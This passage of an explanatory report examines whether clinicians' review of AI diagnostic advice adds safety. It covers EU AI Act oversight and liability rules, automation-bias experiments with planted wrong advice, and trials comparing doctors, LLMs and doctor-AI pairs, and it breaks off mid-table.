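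- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These duties give a doctor the right tools for review, but a doctor who is aware of her own automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, may still accept the software's next mistake, particularly if she has no other information about the patient. Article 14 also does not require a second person to confirm a diagnosis, although when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

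Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Under Article 14, the developer either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation using the system to carry out. But a doctor's patient load and a screen that makes approval the default could both contribute to the same missed error, and the developer can't control the patient load, while the hospital can't easily redesign the screen.

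Article 13 of the Act requires developers to state the accuracy users can expect, based on testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Missing laboratory results are foreseeable in any hospital, so regulators could use this wording to demand accuracy figures for incomplete records, but it is uncertain whether they will.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Under it, AI in medical devices and other regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Taylor Wessing notes that this is a year later than the original date. High-risk systems outside these products must comply from 2 December 2027.

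The AI Act's final requirements for medical devices may be narrower than its current text. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, wanted device law alone to cover these devices, and the Commission had proposed something similar in December 2025. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the EU's member states rejected that approach in May 2026. But the Commission can now limit parts of the AI Act where device law already has equivalent requirements. A separate revision of device law was still pending when Taylor Wessing wrote its analysis.

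### Who is liable for a missed error

Ordinary liability law, not the FDA's guidance or Article 14, determines who compensates a patient after a wrong diagnosis, and it varies between US states and between European countries. In general, a court asks whether the doctor took the care a reasonable doctor would have taken in the same situation. Neither following an AI's advice nor signing a note without reading it is a defence in itself. The hospital may also be liable for its staff or for how it introduced the software.

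The software's developer may also be liable if the product was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a doctor's carelessness together injure a patient, the directive makes the developer liable to the patient for all of the harm, although the developer may be able to recover part of the payment from the doctor or hospital.

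The patient still has to prove that the software was defective. One wrong diagnosis isn't enough, because even a very good tool is sometimes wrong when the deciding fact is missing. The directive allows courts to presume a defect in some technically complex cases, but the developer can contest the presumption.

In the United States, the exemption for decision support may help developers defend themselves. A developer that instructs doctors to check the basis of every recommendation can argue that the doctor, not the software, made the decision. Whether a court accepts that argument will depend on state law and on whether the doctor had a realistic chance to check.

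### Does review add safety or only move the blame?

The case for relying on clinicians is strongest when they can obtain information that the software lacks. A doctor can question the patient again, notice that she looks much worse than her vital signs suggest, or order the missing test. Somebody also has to handle patients whose data is missing in ways the developer never tested. A clinician has the authority to delay a decision, which many risk scores and image readers can't do. Strict premarket testing of every tool would also make patients wait longer for tools that might help them.

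Critics reply that the rules assign responsibility to someone who may have no practical way to exercise it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. He adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result.

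Workload makes this worse. In the Chinese trial of the PreA chatbot, specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading its report before the consultation, but they could then get more information from meeting the patient. A doctor who spent 15 seconds on a draft diagnosis and never saw the patient would have little chance of finding a missing fact, yet she would still be responsible for the result because she signed it.

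The objection is therefore most convincing when a doctor signs off on an AI's diagnosis from the same incomplete record the AI used, and much weaker when she examines the patient and has time to act on what she finds. Neither the FDA's fourth condition nor Article 14 clearly distinguishes these situations, because both concern what the software enables a clinician to do.

A hospital can find out which situation it is in by keeping the AI's original answer, the clinician's final diagnosis and the diagnosis that later tests confirm. From these it can calculate e, c and f separately for patients with complete and incomplete records. It needs a fairly large sample. If the AI is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients and doctors correct 60 of those errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. The hospital also has to follow up patients whom nobody flagged, or it will miss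 the errors that no clinician had a chance to review.

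## Whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

Researchers have measured how many of an AI's mistakes clinicians correct by giving them wrong advice on purpose, and clinicians followed much of it.

Automation bias leads clinicians to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things the AI didn't flag (errors of omission). *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link et al., 2023) cites an example of commission from a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

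### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

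| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong rating, even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which can lead to unnecessary further tests.

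An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor product, so it is useful to estimate the radiologists' accuracy at lower error rates. If e is the AI's error rate, then

accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right suggestions + e × accuracy with wrong suggestions

| AI's error rate | AI alone | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 70% | 62% | 64% | 71% |
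| 10% | 90% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

The radiologists become more accurate as the AI improves, but they fall further behind it. With an AI error rate of 5%, most of their mistakes come from rejecting correct suggestions, which they did about a fifth of the time. Some of those rejections may matter little, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart.

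These estimates assume that radiologists would treat each suggestion the same way whatever the AI's error rate, but people may check a more accurate AI less carefully. On the other hand, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the readings had no consequences for patients, and radiologists may take more care when their readings affect patients.

A more basic problem is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch's team acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The radiologists might have rated some of the 12 incorrectly anyway, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% the wrong advice caused.

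A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The wrong marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers, but these readers had suspected something in 11 of the 30 readings even without AI, so an experiment with no unaided readings would have overstated the AI's effect.

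### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

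Whether this harms patients overall depends on how many cancers the software misses. Suppose it misses 10 cancers out of 100. Readers would find about 7 of those 10 on their own but only 4 with the software. To offset that loss, the software would have to help them find at least 3 more of the other 90 than they would alone, which is quite possible with good software. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the 32-point drop may not hold in ordinary screening.

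Errors of omission are also harder for a reviewer to catch. A wrong mark gives the radiologist a specific spot to examine and reject, but a missed cancer is unmarked, just like healthy tissue.

### Biased predictions for patients with breathing problems

Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. The participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than one of these, or none.

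In the study described in Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, each clinician saw up to nine patients: two without help, six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. The AI scored each disease from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, the researchers biased the scores, for example by raising the score for pneumonia in people over 80 or for heart failure in people with obesity.

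The 457 clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with the sound model, and 61.7% with the biased model. They chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% with the biased model.

Because the experiment measured accuracy without AI, it gives a fairer estimate of the harm than the mammography study does. The sound model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while the biased model's lowered it by 11.3, nearly four times as much. If these effects held in practice, clinicians who received sound predictions for four patients in five and biased ones for the fifth would be about as accurate as they were without AI.

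The clinicians answered an online survey and could not go back to the patient. The scores also show that putting a number beside a diagnosis doesn't protect clinicians when the number is wrong.

### Flawed advice from LLMs

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested LLM advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

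The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given unchanged advice and 76.1% in the group given the flawed set. The 76.1% figure includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of nearly 29 points. The effect on physicians who read the errors was probably larger because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

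*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that supports the same conclusion. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Liu and colleagues also report that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This almost certainly refers to odds, because a tenfold rise in probability is impossible for anyone who is already right more than 10% of the time. If a clinician would be right half the time alone, a tenfold rise in the odds would make her right about 91% of the time.

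Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

#### Agreeing with advice they never saw

Clinicians can also agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial that can separate these mistakes from ones caused by the AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. An AI system built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them.

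| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with a wrong AI suggestion | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

Doctors' answers matched 40.4% of the wrong suggestions when they had not seen them and 56.9% when they had. On these figures, seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement by about 17 percentage points. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points, so the trial suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

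The hidden suggestions matter for reducing these errors because a warning not to trust the AI might help a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis, but it wouldn't help one who had reached the same wrong diagnosis herself and needs another fact about the patient. Both the doctors and the AI had little information in this trial, because the simulated patients declined all imaging and laboratory tests and the AI had access only to the conversation.

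Overall, the doctors were more accurate with the system. After statistical adjustment, their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the system, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the comparison group had no reference materials, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the system.

Estimates of c, the share of AI errors that clinicians correct, varied widely across the trials. They were about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 46% for very experienced ones, and roughly 62% for Qazi's physicians. In the Spanish trial, c was at most 43%, because a doctor who disagreed with a wrong suggestion could still have been wrong. For comparison, the break-even value was 45% in the earlier example, where the AI had a 10% error rate.

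The Chinese trial of the PreA chatbot provides some counter-evidence from real consultations. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes by specialists who had read PreA's report from notes by those who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot's content. The result does count against wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses among hundreds of patients. The researchers also didn't plant errors to see whether specialists would notice them.

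### Do explanations help?

Jabbour's team tested whether explanations help clinicians see where the AI went wrong by giving 226 of the 457 clinicians heat maps, which colour the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the AI. With the sound model, heat maps raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5%. With the biased model, they raised it only slightly from 61.7%, even though they often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. None of the participants were radiologists, who might have found those maps more suspicious.

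The format of an LLM's explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong first diagnoses they followed |
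|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five, with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

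The 12.2-point gain must have other causes, and one is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. They note that this restriction also removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

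The result for the ranked list is surprising, because a list is supposed to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. For three of the seven patients whose first-listed diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. Alternatively, these may have been the cases that radiologists find hardest. Each format's figure for wrong diagnoses comes from only four to seven cases, the formats were tested on partly different cases, and the researchers don't report how often radiologists working alone made the same mistakes.

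### Training, deciding first and showing uncertainty

The flawed advice misled Qazi's physicians even though all of them had taken the 20-hour training course. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it. Experience partly protected radiologists, but that protection may not last if routine use of AI weakens skills, as one colonoscopy study suggests it might.

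A popular proposal is to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer. Liu and colleagues recommend a teaching method in which trainees explain their own reasoning first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then reconsidered their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

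A doctor who has already committed to an answer can still give it up for a bad reason. Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. The evidence still lacks an experiment that randomly assigns doctors to see wrong advice either before or after they decide, and counts both the errors they avoid and the correct suggestions they reject.

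The remedy with the best evidence is showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families.

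Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores on a similar measure by 14 points. If the harm was about the same this time, the signals prevented roughly half of it. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the improvement.

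The traffic light may have looked better in the study than it would in a clinic, because the researchers inserted errors that ChatGPT hadn't made itself, and other models could probably detect many of them. But if a triage note leaves out a new medicine, all three models lack the same fact, and they may agree on the same wrong diagnosis, which would produce a green light.

### No test with incomplete records

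A more direct remedy would be to list the missing data, as the FDA recommends. The Spanish copilot came closest to this, because it suggested questions and examinations during the consultation. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the copilot, about 35 seconds on average. But the doctors saw the prompts and the suggested diagnoses together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

None of these experiments reports a comparison of how clinicians responded to wrong advice when records were complete and when they were incomplete. Within each experiment, clinicians had the same kinds of information for every patient.

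| Experiment | Information available for every patient |
|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray |
| Spitzer and colleagues | About 55 words of text and at least one scan |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Answers to the doctor's questions, examination and simple bedside tests |
| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List* | History and vital signs |

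*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* is a 2021 trial in Japan with 22 physicians and 16 vignettes. The AI's list of ten diagnoses included the right one in eight vignettes and omitted it in the other eight. This design is well suited to measuring whether physicians rely too much on AI when patient data is incomplete. But the trial had no fuller version of each vignette for comparison, so it can't show whether the missing tests made the AI's errors harder to catch.

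Comparing the experiments doesn't solve the problem, because they also differ in their clinicians, their cases and how obvious the errors were. So nobody knows how much c falls when information is missing. A visibly incomplete record could even make doctors more suspicious, and they might reject more of the AI's advice, right or wrong.

A suitable experiment would use a complete and an incomplete version of each case, pair each version with right and wrong advice, and include clinicians who get no advice. This last group is essential because, as the Spanish trial showed, doctors often make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. If doctors corrected 60% of errors on complete records and 45% on incomplete ones, researchers would need about 170 readings with wrong advice for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because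 one doctor's readings tend to resemble each other. Adding a list of the missing items to half of the incomplete records would also test the FDA's recommendation.

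## Whether doctors with AI do better than either alone

Doctors who follow some of an AI's mistakes may still diagnose more patients correctly with the AI than without it. But the AI alone might do better still, so this improvement doesn't settle whether to pair them. Many studies only compare doctors who use an AI with doctors who don't, so they can't show whether the two together do better than either alone.

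### What a pair needs

A doctor and an AI together can do better than the better of the two alone only if they make different mistakes and can tell which diagnosis is right when they disagree. Suppose the AI diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and the doctor 70%. The table shows two ways their mistakes could overlap.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 68% |
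| Only the AI right | 24% | 12% |
| Only the doctor right | 14% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 18% |

A pair that always settled on the right answer when either had it would reach 94% accuracy with unrelated mistakes, but only 82% with shared ones. Real pairs will sometimes choose wrongly. If they keep every diagnosis that both got right and never find one that both missed, then

pair's accuracy = share both right + s × share only one right

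where s is how often they choose correctly when only one is right. Choosing by coin toss gives 75% accuracy in either column, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the pair must choose correctly more than 63% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated (24 ÷ 38) and more than 86% of the time if they mostly share them (12 ÷ 14).

Missing data can lead the AI and the doctor to make different mistakes. Suppose an AI has only the triage note for a drowsy 82-year-old, while the doctor has phoned the patient's daughter about her mother's new tablets. The doctor can then be right where the AI has little chance. She can also tell more easily which of them is right if she knows the AI never received that fact. But she may give up a correct diagnosis if she assumes the AI already allowed for the tablets. If she had read only the same triage note, the pair would be closer to the right-hand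 column.

### GPT-4 with and without physicians

The best-known trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid gave physicians and the model the same patient information. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with GPT-4 plus their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, or with the usual resources alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The researchers also gave the vignettes to GPT-4 three times without a physician.

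| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment, GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores by 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. As Sánchez points out, that range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30.

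These scores cover the whole written answer, not just the final diagnosis. Physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely and suggest up to three next steps. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, no more than the supporting findings for one of the three possibilities, and blank answers earned nothing. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from filling in every box thoroughly, which takes a model seconds and a physician several minutes. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

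The physicians may also never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, but the physicians had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once before. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

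#### Why a vignette favours the model

The vignettes contained the history, examination findings and laboratory results that clinicians had already collected and summarised. Physicians in the trial couldn't question or examine the patients. So in the cases counted in the "only the doctor right" row, the physician had no information about the patient that GPT-4 lacked.

On a ward, the doctor would regain that advantage, and GPT-4 would depend on whatever someone typed in. Its 16-point lead might shrink or disappear. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without physician oversight, because the test left out interviewing patients and collecting data. The trial shows that physicians can have a strong model available and gain little from it, but not that they would outperform it on a ward.

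### Radiologists who knew more than the AI

In one radiology experiment, doctors were in some cases given patient information that the AI lacked. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

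The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference standard, the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad categories, shadowing in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their estimates, whether or not they also had the history, even though the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists and the AI made somewhat different mistakes, and a radiologist working with the AI could have done better than either alone.

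The benefit of seeing the patient's history is small, and the study's design may have exaggerated it. The five experts who set the reference standard had also read the history, so radiologists who saw it were more likely to agree with them.

#### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to them. This helped when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. On average, the two effects cancelled out.

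Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence:

final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of disease, which lets evidence be added instead of multiplied. An ideal reader would set b and d to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to her own. In the version that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as completely independent of theirs.

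Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction, taken at face value, would multiply those odds by eight. With the measured weights, her estimate rises to about 34%.

- If the AI has detected something she missed, the correct answer is 67%, and she has moved too little.
- If the AI has reacted to the same shadow that she had already considered, it adds nothing. The correct answer is still 20%, and she has moved too far.

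A radiologist who gave the AI too little weight would still move in the right direction, so she would only lose some of its benefit. But if she counts the same evidence twice, she can become less accurate than she was without help. Double counting also explains how radiologists can underuse an AI on average and still be misled by it in particular cases.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI, taking the cost of radiologists' time into account. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This conclusion applies only if radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists using the AI's prediction.

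### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) extends the comparison beyond radiology by pooling 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the accuracy or quality of work by people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

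| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, although there are signs that journals favour studies with that result. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

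Two of the tasks show the difference clearly because they had the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If we assume that people and AI made unrelated mistakes, we can use the formula for the pair's accuracy to calculate s, the share of cases where only one side was right and people chose the correct answer. With the hotel reviews, people chose correctly in about 60% of these cases, but they would have been right in 69% if they had always sided with the AI. With the birds, they chose correctly in about 86%, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

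Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so a pair could match a stronger AI only if the person accepted the AI's answer nearly every time they disagreed.

#### Limits for medicine

The participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and results varied so much between experiments that we can infer little from the averages about any one clinic. The experiments also predate most LLM trials. About 85% of the measured effects came from tasks with a fixed set of options, but doctors often have to think of the diagnosis themselves.

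The inclusion rules matter more for patients with incomplete records. The analysis covers only tasks the AI could do alone, which leaves out those where a person must supply part of what it needs. Taking a history from a confused patient and then asking an LLM for a diagnosis could be one such task. Most of the decision experiments also had the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the work in advance.

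Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This makes the traffic-light trial's result less encouraging, although the signal in that trial came from three models and the participants were all physicians.

Whether doctors or AI diagnose better may depend on the doctors' experience. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, Long, Wang and Yang (2026) tested a diagnostic tool on 74 cases. It was right in 85.1%, compared with 94.6% for consultants and 73.5% for residents and fellows. If the pattern in the 106 experiments held there, both groups would do better with the tool than alone, but trainees using it would still do worse than the tool by itself.

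#### Whether people learn

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that experiments have given people too little chance to learn how to work with an AI, and calls for tests that build in learning. In practice, clinicians use the same tool for months, and their behaviour changes. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

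The radiologists may have learned when the software is right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report on cases in which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within that time, so the share of mistaken overrides could be well below 54%.

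### Certified software that saved time

Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that a tool makes doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed, an LLM for physicians, received the EU's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the tool with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted the study on medRxiv in 2026 without peer review. The control group could use any resource except LLMs, according to Syfrah, a site that reproduces the trial's registry entry.

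| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct before using them | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) is the source of the accuracy figures from before the physicians used any help. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group with the LLM took less than half as long. The difference in the top-three figures was not statistically significant.

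Prof. Valmed alone ranked the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the physicians who used it. The trial had only three cases, all rare or unusual diseases from published reports, so the tool would get that score if it solved the same case every time and always missed the other two. Physicians who mostly accepted its answer would score about the same, and the researchers found signs of substantial overreliance. The trial is too narrow to show how the tool performs on everyday patients, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

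Saving nearly two minutes without losing accuracy is still useful, particularly if the doctor spends that time examining the patient. But she may not feel the need to, because average confidence in the LLM group rose by 18 points, from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose by only 11. The control group was overconfident too, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

### Trials that found a gain

Other trials have found that LLMs help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. The trial used the same model as Goh's, at the same three institutions and over an overlapping period, so the results probably differ because of the task. Several courses of action may be reasonable for one patient, and a suggestion the physician hadn't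 considered can improve a plan without replacing it, whereas a second diagnosis usually competes with the first.

Less experienced users may also gain more. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, report an improvement among students, whereas ALLIANCE found none among physicians in the same specialty. Gains over people working alone would be expected from the 106 experiments, but they don't show that a student with an LLM does better than the LLM alone.

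Another approach is to change how doctors and AI work together. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on Goh's results with a custom version of GPT-4 that combines the clinician's reasoning with its own and supports discussion of where they differ. This is a sensible response to the radiologists' mistakes, because a doctor who sees which findings support each opinion can tell whether the AI has added anything new. The doctor would still need to supply any fact missing from the record.

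### Should review stop where the AI is stronger?

If doctors make a stronger AI less accurate, a hospital could drop their review and let the AI decide, which would also free doctors for other patients. GPT-4's 92% and the loss of 0.54 across the experiments both support dropping the review. The usual reply is that the AI was stronger on cases where someone had already collected the facts, and may not be stronger when facts are missing.

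The radiology experiment weakens that reply. Its radiologists could see a patient history that the AI lacked, but the AI's predictions still didn't help them, so extra information doesn't guarantee a better joint decision. However, the AI had everything it needed to read the X-ray, and the radiologists couldn't examine the patient or order another test. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reading images than about diagnosing a patient on arrival.

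Hospitals also don't have to use the same arrangement for every patient. Suppose that 70% of patients have complete records, 30% have incomplete ones, and doctors examine every patient they diagnose.

| | Complete records | Thin records | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 60% | 81% |
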